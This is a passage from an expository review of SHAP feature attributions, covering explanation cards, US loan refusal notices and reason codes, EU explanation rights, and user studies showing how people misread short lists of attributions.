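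They also concede that their definition is binary and doesn't measure how informative an explanation is. Trees of depth 3 and depth 300 both count as simple, although a SHAP list for the shallow tree is surely more informative.

### Explanation cards

Besides using a simpler model, a provider can make SHAP values informative by adding a guarantee of local stability. This means that, for everyone in some region around the person, each feature's SHAP value is within a stated tolerance of that person's. Günther and colleagues (2026) prove that SHAP values with such a guarantee are informative if the region contains a positive share of the population and the tolerances are small enough. Because of the sum property, the guarantee also ensures that the model's output for anyone in the region differs from the person's by at most the sum of the tolerances.

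The paper proposes that providers put this kind of information on an explanation card, together with plain instructions on what the reader may conclude. Its main SHAP example is a card for a doctor whose software predicts heart disease. The patient is 43, and age has a SHAP value of −0.22. A doctor might draw three conclusions from this:

- Similar patients of about the same age have similar values.
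- The patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, if 53-year-olds have a value of around zero.
- The predicted risk rises with age, if the SHAP values do.

None of them is safe in general. In one of the paper's examples, patients of nearly the same age have attributions for age with opposite signs. In another, the attributions rise steadily with age, yet raising the patient's age in the input and keeping the other details the same lowers the predicted risk. The attributions for other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age, which a plot of the age attributions doesn't show.

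The card therefore plots the age SHAP values of the 50 patients most similar to this one, with a fitted curve. Then, for each of these patients, it changes the age, runs the model again and records how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest changes. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the curve as the approximate effect of age for patients like this one. If they are far apart, this is a warning that the SHAP plot doesn't reflect how the prediction changes.

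The conclusions about risk at other ages hold exactly if the model is additive. Günther and colleagues prove an approximate version for a region. Suppose that, for each of the d features, the variance of its SHAP value among people with the same value for that feature is at most ε on average. Then an additive model matches the real one with a mean squared error of at most d²ε.

The bound can be loose. Suppose each of the lender's six facts is true of half its applicants, independently of the others, and the region includes all applicants. Given the feature's own value, the SHAP values of the short history and the many applications each have a variance of 1, and those of the other four features have a variance of 0. The bound is then 36, a typical error of 6 points, while the additive model's actual mean squared error is 4, a typical error of 2 points.

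On a card for the invented applicant, the dotted lines for the missed payment would coincide, because removing it lowers everyone's score by 12. The lines for the many recent applications would be 8 points apart, because removing those applications lowers the score by 9 for people with a short history and by 1 for everyone else. That gap would show the applicant that they should not rely on the SHAP value of 5.

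But those two lines would be the same for the third lender, whose formula treats the two facts as overlapping warnings, because there the drop is 1 point with a short history and 9 points without one. The applicant needs the figure for their own case, which takes one more run of the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this remedy, and on this question the card is useful mostly because of the reruns.

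The paper also gives a card without SHAP values for a loan applicant. The card's advice for someone without savings is to open an account with 100 Deutschmarks, the currency of the old German dataset behind the example. According to the card, the advice holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but a change of job or in the number of dependants could undo it. A lay reader could act on this card more easily than on the doctor's, as Günther and colleagues acknowledge when they call SHAP cards more technical.

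The paper suggests that cards could help providers meet the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act, which require instructions that let professional users interpret a high-risk system's output. Those rules apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027. The paper leaves it to future user studies to find out which conclusions people draw from explanations and whether cards prevent mistaken ones.

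## Loan refusals explained by up to four reasons

In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan has to give the applicant its main reasons in an adverse action notice. These notices usually list no more than four reasons, even if the lender's model uses hundreds of features. They are the main real-world example of deliberately partial explanations, and lenders often use SHAP to choose the reasons.

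### What the law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements the Act through Regulation B and explains the notice rules in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. Lenders must notify applicants of their decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application.

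The figure of four comes from this commentary, in which the CFPB advises that disclosing more than four reasons "is not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The commentary cites no evidence for this, and Regulation B itself sets no number. The Fair Credit Reporting Act has a similar figure. Under that law, a lender that relied on a credit score must disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or up to five if one of them is the number of credit inquiries. Disclosing those factors doesn't satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires the reasons for the refusal itself.

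The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if applicants may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

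These rules are hard to reconcile for a model that spreads its score over many features, because more than four of those features may matter about equally. The commentary sets no threshold for a principal reason, such as a minimum share of the total.

The commentary describes two ways to choose the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and select the factors where the applicant falls furthest below it. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Any method that gives substantially similar results is also acceptable. If a scorecard adds up points for each factor, the comparison with all applicants gives the same numbers as SHAP with marginal sampling, so using SHAP for more complex models extends an existing practice.

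The two approved comparisons can still disagree. Suppose each of the invented lender's six facts is true of half its applicants, independently of the others, and that "only just passed" means a score from 45 to 50. These are the applicant's SHAP values against each group:

| Feature | All applicants | Applicants who only just passed |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ Missed payment | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| x₂ High credit use | 4.5 | 6.0 |
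| x₃ Long employment | −5.0 | −6.7 |
| x₄ Recent move | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| x₅ Short credit history | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| x₆ Many recent applications | 3.5 | 4.6 |

The missed payment drops from first place to fourth because seven in nine of the applicants who only just passed had also missed a payment. The lender's choice of comparison would affect which reasons appear in a notice that gives only one or two, but a notice that gives four would name the same four facts under either comparison. This is a good argument for giving four reasons.

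### The withdrawn circulars

Two CFPB circulars applied these rules to complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau took the position that a lender can't use a model so complex that the lender is unable to give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. Under *Circular 2023-03* (2023), ticking a reason on the checklist in Regulation B's sample forms was enough only if that reason was specific and a principal reason for the decision.

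The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau reasoned that it should reissue lawful guidance only if necessary to reduce the compliance burden.

The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give accurate and specific reasons whatever kind of scoring system they use. But lenders and applicants lost the bureau's explicit statement of how that duty applies to machine learning. The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. According to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the three core changes end liability for neutral practices that have unequal effects, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict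 special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these concerns the reasons in a notice.

### From SHAP values to reason codes

FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies financial technology, worked with researchers at Stanford to test software that lenders can use for this task. In their report, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) describe how lenders produce a notice in two steps.

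To explain a refusal with SHAP, a lender usually takes the four features that most raised the applicant's predicted risk of default. It then translates them into reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Software often does this, but someone at the lender has to decide which code goes with each feature.

Lenders often group correlated or logically related features under one code, so four codes may account for much more of the score than any four features. But grouping makes the reasons less precise. An applicant who reads "delinquent credit obligations" can't tell which of several payment records counted against them, or whether that record was wrong. A refusal can also come from a rule outside the model, such as an automatic refusal after a bankruptcy. Such a rule has no SHAP value, but the CFPB requires the lender to disclose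 it.

Sorting the SHAP values correctly matters as much as translating them into reasons. The four largest positive SHAP values for the invented applicant belong to the missed payment, high credit use, the short history and the many applications. If the lender sorts by size and ignores the sign, long employment replaces the many applications. The notice would then cite "length of employment", and the applicant would probably think they hadn't worked long enough, even though their long employment lowered the risk score by 10 points.

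The faulty notice has the higher absolute share, 83% against 72%. A lender that chose its reasons to maximize this share would give a false reason for the refusal.

### Which changes would reverse the refusal

An applicant who wants to apply again needs to know what would change the decision. These are the results of changing one fact about the invented applicant and leaving the other five alone:

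| Fact changed | SHAP value | New score | Decision | How it could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ Missed payment | 12 | 44 | Approve | Only by correcting an error |
| x₂ High credit use | 9 | 47 | Approve | By paying down debt |
| x₃ Long employment | −10 | 66 | Refuse | By leaving the job |
| x₄ Recent move | 3 | 53 | Refuse | By waiting |
| x₅ Short credit history | 7 | 45 | Approve | By waiting |
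| x₆ Many recent applications | 5 | 47 | Approve | By not applying for a while |

The letter that names only the missed payment and high credit use covers 46% of the total absolute SHAP value, but it omits two facts that would each reverse the refusal if changed. One of them, the many recent applications, is among the easiest to change. A letter naming high credit use and the many applications would cover only 30%, but the applicant could reverse the refusal by changing either one.

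The share is misleading here because SHAP splits joint effects between features. High credit use gets a higher value than the short history, although changing the history lowers the score by more. The share also does not reflect what a person can change.

Finally, the share doesn't depend on the distance to the cutoff. The applicant needs to lose 6 points, so a 12-point reduction is no better than a 9-point one. If the formula started at 40 instead of 30, every SHAP value and share would stay the same, but the applicant would score 66, and no single change would be enough to get the loan.

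### Responsiveness scores

Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, propose choosing reasons by whether changing them would help. The responsiveness score of feature j for a person x is

μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = target | a ∈ Aⱼ(x) )

where the target is the outcome the person wants and Aⱼ(x) is the set of possible changes to feature j. The score is the proportion of those changes that lead to approval. A score of 0 means that no change to the feature alone would work, and a score of 1 means that any change would.

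The possible changes must be realistic. Applicants can't change their age at will, a count of late payments must be a whole number, and if the account history gets longer, the account holder must also get older. The lender writes these limits as constraints. A program then lists every permitted change, or a sample if there are too many, and runs the model on each.

One of the paper's examples is a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve this person with two loans or none but refuse them with one. Two of the three possible changes to the number of loans work, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works and scores 1, while age scores 0.

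Cheon and colleagues tested SHAP on three public lending datasets: FICO's home-equity data, German Credit and Give Me Some Credit. They trained several models on each, explained every refusal with SHAP's top four features and checked whether changing any one of the four could bring approval. These are the results for two kinds of model, as percentages of refused applicants:

| Data and model | A single feature could reverse the refusal | SHAP's four include such a feature | SHAP's four include none |
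|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, logistic regression | 41.0 | 22.7 | 77.3 |
| FICO, XGBoost | 25.3 | 17.7 | 82.3 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 74.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| German Credit, XGBoost | 68.2 | 0.9 | 99.1 |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4 | 53.2 | 46.8 |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 76.0 | 56.7 | 43.3 |

The last column combines two problems: some people had no single feature that could help them, and SHAP failed to name a useful feature for some of the others. On the FICO data with logistic regression, 59% of refused applicants had no single feature that could help, and SHAP named a useful one for 55% of the rest. On Give Me Some Credit, SHAP named a useful feature for about three quarters of the people who had one.

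On German Credit, around 70% of refused applicants could have reversed the decision with one change, but SHAP almost never named it. This is probably because people can change only nine of the dataset's 36 features, so an ordinary ranking consists mostly of features they can't change. When Cheon and colleagues removed the unchangeable features from SHAP's ranking, about a third of the lists included a useful feature. Overall, LIME did about as badly as SHAP, failing to name a useful feature for between 42% and 100% of people.

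On the FICO data, 22% of the people refused by the logistic regression and 53% of those refused by XGBoost could not have been approved under any combination of permitted changes. Their SHAP explanations still listed four reasons, including some, such as heavy use of revolving credit, that look like things they could improve.

A notice can name a useful feature and still mislead the applicant if it doesn't give the direction and size of the change needed. In their second experiment, Cheon and colleagues kept the original continuous values in Give Me Some Credit, which they had split into bands in the first. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66%, refused them at 55% and approved them again at anything below about 50%. Another applicant earned $4,100 a month and could get the loan only by earning at least $581 less. In this experiment,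 only 6% of SHAP's lists included a feature that could get the loan approved if changed, kept working past some threshold and had to move in the direction most people would expect.

Irregularities like these are faults in the model, and a lender could prevent many of them by requiring the predicted risk to only rise or only fall as each feature increases. Responsiveness scores are still useful for finding them, but they are calculated by changing one feature at a time and assuming that all permitted changes are equally likely. A permitted change may also be out of reach for a particular person.

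Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders could comply with the law by using responsiveness scores in place of SHAP, but that seems doubtful in the United States. Regulation B's commentary forbids lenders from leaving out a principal reason, and a missed payment, which nobody can undo, is often the main reason for a refusal. The paper also suggests withholding explanations from people whose refusal is final, but the law entitles them to reasons too. Responsiveness scores would fit better as an addition to the notice.

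### Testing the tools on 3,000 refusals

Blattner and colleagues tested whether the reasons behaved as good reasons should, because they had no known correct answers to compare the tools with. From credit-bureau records for 2009 to 2017, they took 3,000 credit-card applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10%, the cutoff for refusal. The four main models were a logistic regression and a small neural network, each with 44 features, and an XGBoost model and a larger neural network built from the full set of 652. Five companies and the researchers, who used open-source software, produced four reasons for each refusal. Six of the nine resulting sets of reasons came from SHAP and three from LIME.

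The researchers ran two tests of fidelity, meaning how well the reasons reflect the model's behaviour. In the first, they looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should refuse the lookalikes too. In the second, they moved the four features in a favourable direction, within the range seen in the data, and checked whether the model now approved the person. These are the average results, with the XGBoost model and the larger neural network combined as "complex models":

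| How the four features were chosen | Lookalikes approved, complex models | Lookalikes approved, logistic regression | Approved after the change, complex models | Approved after the change, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 27% | 2% | 2% |

On the complex models, SHAP was clearly better than LIME, which was not much better than chance. Ranking features by positive values was also important. Two of the SHAP tools ranked them by size regardless of sign, and for one of these tools the model approved 24% of the lookalikes. The invented lender shows why, since it refuses every applicant who shares the four facts with the largest positive SHAP values but approves half of those who share the four with the largest values regardless of sign.

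Under the complex models, 96% of the lookalikes were refused, but improving the four features got only 13% of applicants approved. Blattner and colleagues explain that people who match on the four features tend to match on many related ones as well. Changing only those four leaves the related features as they were. The lookalike test is therefore good evidence that the reasons describe the kind of applicant the model refuses, but weak evidence that those four features are responsible for the refusal.

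Consistency between tools was moderate at best. For the same person and the same model, two tools that ranked by positive SHAP values shared an average of 1.8 of their four reasons for the complex model and 2.4 for the logistic regression. Two LIME tools shared 0.3 and 1.1. Grouping the features into 14 broad categories, such as credit limit or severe delinquency, raised the SHAP tools' overlap on the complex model from 1.8 to 2.3, so some of the disagreement was between features with similar meanings. Retraining or a new reference can change the reasons further.

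Blattner and colleagues also asked companies for a realistic route to approval within a year, ideally with no more than four changes. The results were much worse for complex models:

| Model | Average number of changes suggested | Applicants approved after making them |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% |

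The tool with the best result on XGBoost got 98% of applicants approved, but it suggested an average of 235 changes per applicant. Many suggestions were also unrealistic. For the larger neural network, 43% of the changes were bigger than any one-year change in the data.

The changes that would lead to approval had little in common with the reasons for refusal. For over a third of applicants to the two complex models, a company's suggested changes addressed none of the four reasons it had given for the refusal. This result, from different data and tools, supports Cheon and colleagues' main point that a good explanation of why a model refused someone is usually not a good guide to getting approved.

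The credit bureau hid the names of some features, so the researchers could not test the reason codes that applicants read. They also drew refused applicants from the whole range above the cutoff, and many were probably too far from approval for four changes to be enough. The results might be better for borderline applicants, who have the most to gain from advice.

### Whether a short list is enough

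The best case for short lists is that notices do more than give advice: they also help expose discrimination and let people correct mistakes. If the invented applicant never missed a payment, they can tell from the letter's first reason which record to dispute, and correcting it lowers the score to 44. A letter limited to things the applicant can change would leave out the missed payment, because a real one can't be undone, and the error would remain. To help people find mistakes, a notice should list the features with the largest effects first.

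A longer list would not help an applicant seeking advice much either. Even all six SHAP values don't show which changes would reverse the refusal, because they include neither the cutoff nor the joint effect. Listing hundreds of small contributions from a complex model would leave out the same information and make the notice harder to read. Adding a few words to each of four reasons would help more, for example that the score would be 47 with lower credit use and that the cutoff is 50.

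Short lists are hardest to defend when they omit features that affect the decision. Suppose the lender had confused the applicant with someone else and wrongly recorded the many recent applications. Correcting this would lower the score to 47 and reverse the refusal, but the applicant would have no reason to check because the two-reason letter doesn't mention the applications. Four reasons would be enough to reveal this mistake, but in a model with hundreds of features, an error could easily be in the feature ranked tenth or fiftieth. Blattner and colleagues expect that condensing a complex model into four codes loses more information than condensing a simple one.

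Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from January 1, 2027, Colorado will instead require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and to give them a way to correct inaccuracies. Full disclosure lets customers find any error in the data, however small its contribution. But it doesn't tell them which facts mattered, so it complements a short list of reasons rather than replacing it.

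### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

European law does not specify how many reasons an explanation must give. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk AI system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them, and the Act counts most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applied from August 2, 2026. The EU has since postponed the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, and it is unclear how much practical force the right has before then.

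The older General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it has to give them to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

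The Court also suggested that such an explanation could tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For the invented applicant, the table of single changes gives this information. A list of SHAP values would not, even if it included all six, although the ruling leaves national courts to decide whether a particular explanation is good enough.

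## What people infer from a short list of features

A lender that gives four reasons for refusing a loan knows what it left out, but the applicant doesn't. People who read a short list of features can make three mistakes. They may assume that the unlisted features didn't matter, read an attribution as the effect of changing a feature, or trust the decision more because it came with reasons. Experiments clearly show that people read attributions as effects. They also show that reasons can make people more confident without making them more accurate, but they don't show that refused applicants trust a refusal more when it comes with reasons. The claim that people assume unlisted features didn't matter still rests mostly on argument rather than experiments.

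### Simplicity against completeness

Covert and colleagues describe a trade-off between simplicity and completeness. The more an explanation covers, the harder it is to take in, and the more likely people are to draw the wrong conclusions from it. For the invented applicant, a very simple explanation is one sentence, such as "with lower credit use, your score would be 47". The six SHAP values cover more of the model. A table of the scores for all 64 subsets would be complete, but few people would read it.

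In one user study, people understood SHAP charts less well than simpler explanations. In another, longer explanations took more effort and sometimes made it harder to reach the right conclusion. Psychologists have also found that people are more satisfied with explanations that cite fewer causes. Covert and colleagues suggest grouping features, summarising many predictions at once, or naming the important features without giving numbers. But without the numbers, an applicant told only that four facts counted against them can't tell that the missed payment has more than twice the SHAP value of the many applications.

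They conclude that an incomplete explanation may be more useful than a fuller one if people understand it properly. That includes knowing which questions a partial list can't answer, and a reader who is satisfied with the list may not know this.

### Experiments on how much to show

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguished two properties of an explanation. Soundness is how truthful each part is about the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers. If the lender's formula had no joint term, a letter with two exact reasons would be sound but incomplete. Because the formula does have a joint term, even the full SHAP list is not entirely sound.

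One study tested explanations of a music recommender that chose artists from the listening habits of similar people, then chose songs with an ensemble of 100 decision trees. Each of 17 participants heard up to eight recommended songs, received printed explanations, and said after each song why they thought the system had picked it. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four versions of the explanations. The least complete version showed only five of the 15 similar listeners and left out the overview of the process and the system's certainty. The least sound version explained the song choices with a one-feature decision tree that imitated the ensemble. The researchers scored understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements each person made from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

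Participants with the fullest version got three of the top four scores, and only they could describe how the system selected songs. Most participants with the middle version scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected that version to work best and the fullest one to overwhelm people. The one-feature tree also made the explanations harder to follow, and participants lost trust in them.

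Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness. But participants who had the complete material with the one-feature tree mostly scored low too, so high scores seem to have required both completeness and soundness. With about four people per version, the results are only suggestive. The study's incomplete explanations also left out whole kinds of information, such as how the process worked, whereas a short SHAP list leaves out small contributions.

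*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone with a model saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions. The model used either two of those facts or all eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or didn't.

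In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the real one and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without coefficients. People who saw coefficients were also less likely to correct the model's mistakes on the two odd apartments, and the researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted them. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out the odd layouts nearly eliminated the difference. When the researchers went back to the first two experiments, they found that people who saw all eight coefficients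 had done worst at both guessing the model's predictions and estimating prices.

This is good evidence for brevity, but the short list in these experiments was complete, because the two-feature model used only two features. Listing two features of a model that uses eight would be a different test. The two studies are compatible, since people find a simple model easier to follow and a partial explanation doesn't make a complicated model simple.

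### Whether unlisted features look irrelevant

An applicant who assumed that everything missing from the two-reason letter was irrelevant would overlook the many recent applications, although changing that fact alone would reverse the refusal. Unlisted features can also be stronger than listed ones. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) examines explanations in which language models cite three features as reasons for their own outputs. In an adviser-recommendation task where the models had 18 facts about each client, the paper scored each fact by how necessary and how sufficient it was for the output. Uncited facts often scored higher than the weakest cited one. A SHAP list sorted by size can't fail in quite this way, because it omits only features with smaller SHAP values. But removing an omitted feature can still have a larger effect than removing a listed one. For example, removing the applicant's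 short credit history has a larger effect than removing high credit use.

These results show that the inference would often be wrong, but not whether people make it. The closest evidence on that comes from interviews in *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026). Nine people without machine-learning training saw several explanations of a model that scored requests for a higher credit-card limit. One explanation was a counterfactual, which listed the smallest set of changes that would produce a better score. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in this list were the most important for the current score. One person also reasoned from a missing feature, taking the fact that the number of loans did not need to change as evidence that it had helped the applicant.

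Both inferences were mistakes because a counterfactual doesn't rank features. A SHAP chart does list the features with the largest values, so it is reasonable to infer that the others matter less. It would be wrong to conclude that the others don't matter at all, but the interviews didn't test whether people do this.

*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) provides some evidence that people want to know about an omitted feature. A semi-factual is an "even if" explanation, such as that an applicant would have got the loan even if they had asked for $65,000. Participants saw this side by side with a version that also named the feature that made it true, such as a fair credit score, and judged the longer version more useful to the customer 69% of the time. Because they saw both versions, the result doesn't show what they would have inferred from the shorter one alone.

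A direct test would be easy to run. One group would get the two-reason letter, and another would get the same letter with a line stating that four other facts made up 54% of the total contribution. Both groups would then say whether a change in the number of recent applications could affect the decision. None of the studies described here made that comparison, so it is unproven that people treat unlisted features as irrelevant or that stating the remaining share would stop them.

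### Attributions read as the effect of a change

The evidence that people misread the listed features is much better. Xuan and colleagues also showed their nine interviewees a SHAP chart. All nine correctly identified the features with the biggest impact and whether each had raised or lowered the score. But four also assumed that the sign and size of a contribution showed what would happen if the feature changed. One reasoned that the features with negative contributions had low values, so "we need to increase them".

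The chart does not support that conclusion, and advising someone to raise a low value can be wrong. One applicant in Cheon and colleagues' data could get the loan only by earning less.

Seeing other explanations did not reliably help. When interviewees had all three types of explanation on one screen, including one that showed how the score would change with each feature, many kept relying on the type they liked best. Some used the others only to confirm what they already thought.

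Xuan and colleagues then ran an online experiment, in which 158 people saw SHAP charts and another 158 saw a different type of explanation. Some people saw only the explanation, with a short note about its purpose. Others could also question a chatbot that pointed out when the explanation couldn't answer their question. A third group had a chatbot that did this and then supplied a different explanation that could answer it. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the ten, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". These are the results for SHAP charts:

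| What people had beforehand | Participants | Correct when the chart held the answer | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart only | 54 | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chart and a chatbot that stated its limits | 53 | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| The same, plus a suitable second explanation | 51 | 80.4% | 65.7% |

People with only the chart failed to recognise its limits more than 70% of the time. They made these errors both on the four unanswerable questions about what would happen if a feature changed or what the applicant should change, and on the two about the model's behaviour for other people.

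The chatbot may have taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often regardless of the question. That can't explain the whole improvement, because accuracy also rose on questions the chart could answer. People in the chatbot groups also spent about six minutes longer on the study, which may explain some of the gain. The statement of limits helped, but people still got half of the unanswerable questions wrong, which is a reason not to expect too much from a line about the remaining share.

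The model had only six features, so these errors can't be mainly due to many features being left out. Showing more SHAP values would not correct them.

An earlier experiment by Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people in the United Kingdom on four types of explanation for simple models of disease risk. One was a bar chart of each feature's importance to the model as a whole, rather than SHAP values for one person. People correctly judged statements about what this chart showed 68% of the time. They also judged statements that the chart couldn't settle, such as that raising someone's BMI and insulin would raise their predicted risk. Those who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than those who correctly answered that they couldn't infer it.

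Researchers make a related mistake when they treat attributions as facts about the world. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, searched more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used them to explain a model. Of these, 42% drew conclusions about the data rather than the model, such as which smartphone features customers prefer or what makes hotel guests satisfied. The 42% includes papers whose conclusions were only about associations, but a typical phrase was that a feature "has a positive impact" on the outcome.

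Even the sign of a SHAP value can mislead. Suppose half of the lender's applicants have missed a payment and the reference group is all applicants. Someone who has never missed one gets a SHAP value of 12 × (0 − 0.5), or −6, for that feature. A researcher who read the sign as the direction of the relationship would conclude that missed payments lower the risk. Dividing −6 by −0.5, the applicant's difference from the average, gives the correct effect of 12 points.

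Ragodos and colleagues recommend this correction as the quickest way to improve SHAP, but it didn't remove the problem in their tests. They simulated data from linear formulas, so they knew each feature's true effect. SHAP and LIME often got the signs and rankings of these effects wrong, and the errors grew with the number of features. The researchers advise using attributions to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other means.

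### How well people think they understand the model

People who misread an explanation may still feel that they understand the model. In a related bias, the illusion of explanatory depth, people believe they know how something like a bicycle works until they have to explain it. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether SHAP values produce this illusion in people without technical training.

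Participants played private lenders on an invented website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a risk of default predicted by a random forest with seven features. Red or blue shading marked the features that raised or lowered the risk, and the exact SHAP value appeared when they pointed at a cell. The table left out effects smaller than one percentage point. Participants could load more requests and try out made-up ones.

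They rated their own understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7. A 4 meant that they understood the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant that they knew the importance of individual values and how features interacted. One group of 40 did the study with a moderator present, and 107 crowd workers did it alone:

| When people rated their understanding | Crowd workers | Moderated group |
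|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the predictions | 4.33 | not asked |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After a test on the model's predictions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

After seeing their test results, 72% of the crowd workers and 63% of the moderated group gave a lower rating than they had after exploring the SHAP values. Six of the test's eight questions asked which of five ranges a prediction fell into, and the other two asked people to pick the riskiest or safest of three applicants. The crowd workers got an average of 2.66 questions right and the moderated group 2.85, while guessing would give 1.86.

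The six moderated participants who thought aloud all noticed that features interacted, but they often over- or underestimated how much. They also tended to remember a pattern by a few features, for example that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and to overlook another feature that contributed to it. This resembles treating unlisted features as irrelevant, except that the participants had shortened the list themselves.

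Chromik and colleagues show convincingly that people overrated their understanding, but the SHAP values account for only part of this. The crowd workers rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any SHAP values, and seeing them raised the rating by only 0.42. Everyone took the test after seeing SHAP values, so we can't tell whether the explanations improved anyone's score. The test was also demanding, because it asked people to work out how the whole model behaves from explanations of individual loans. Everyone saw a table without the smallest effects, so we also can't tell whether leaving them out made any difference.

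### Confidence without accuracy

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, from April 2026, is the largest test of SHAP lists in decision-making. It compared eight ways of filling in absent features. Its 37 participants reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets, two on credit and one each on card fraud, income and maternal health. For each case, they decided whether there was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

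The screen showed the model's score, the applicant's or customer's data, a bar chart of the four features with the largest absolute SHAP values, and short reasons generated from those values. The models had between 6 and 54 features, so the chart left out between 2 and 50 of them. Only the type of SHAP value changed from case to case, and some cases had no explanation, as a control.

The results are odds ratios, adjusted for differences between reviewers and cases. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means no difference from having no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average of the eight types:

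| How the SHAP values treat absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional sampling | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Changed just enough to reach a different output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Fixed at the average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Sampled from records with chosen outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| Joint-marginal sampling | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Fixed at zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
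| Marginal sampling | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Sampled evenly across the possible range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |

No type of SHAP value reliably improved accuracy, and the accuracy estimates fall on both sides of 1. All eight estimates for confidence are above 1, though the effect is clear only for the first three. An odds ratio of 1.58 is substantial, since it would raise the share of decisions that reviewers rate "strong" from 50% without an explanation to 61% with one. Explanations also didn't reliably save time on the slowest cases.

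The accuracy result doesn't rule out a useful benefit, because the standard errors are about 0.14 to 0.23. If reviewers were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the estimate for values fixed at zero would be compatible with an accuracy of about 74% to 86% with one. Case difficulty mattered far more than the explanation. Accuracy fell when the model's score was wrong, with an odds ratio of 0.19.

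*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* also tested whether standard quality scores predict what people think of an explanation. None of the scores was positively associated with clarity or confidence, including sparsity (measured by the L1/L2 ratio), which many researchers assume makes explanations easier to understand. The type of explanation that sampled from records with chosen outputs had the most concentrated attributions and the best insertion score, but reviewers found it more confusing than average. Joint-marginal sampling, which they found clearest, had middling sparsity.

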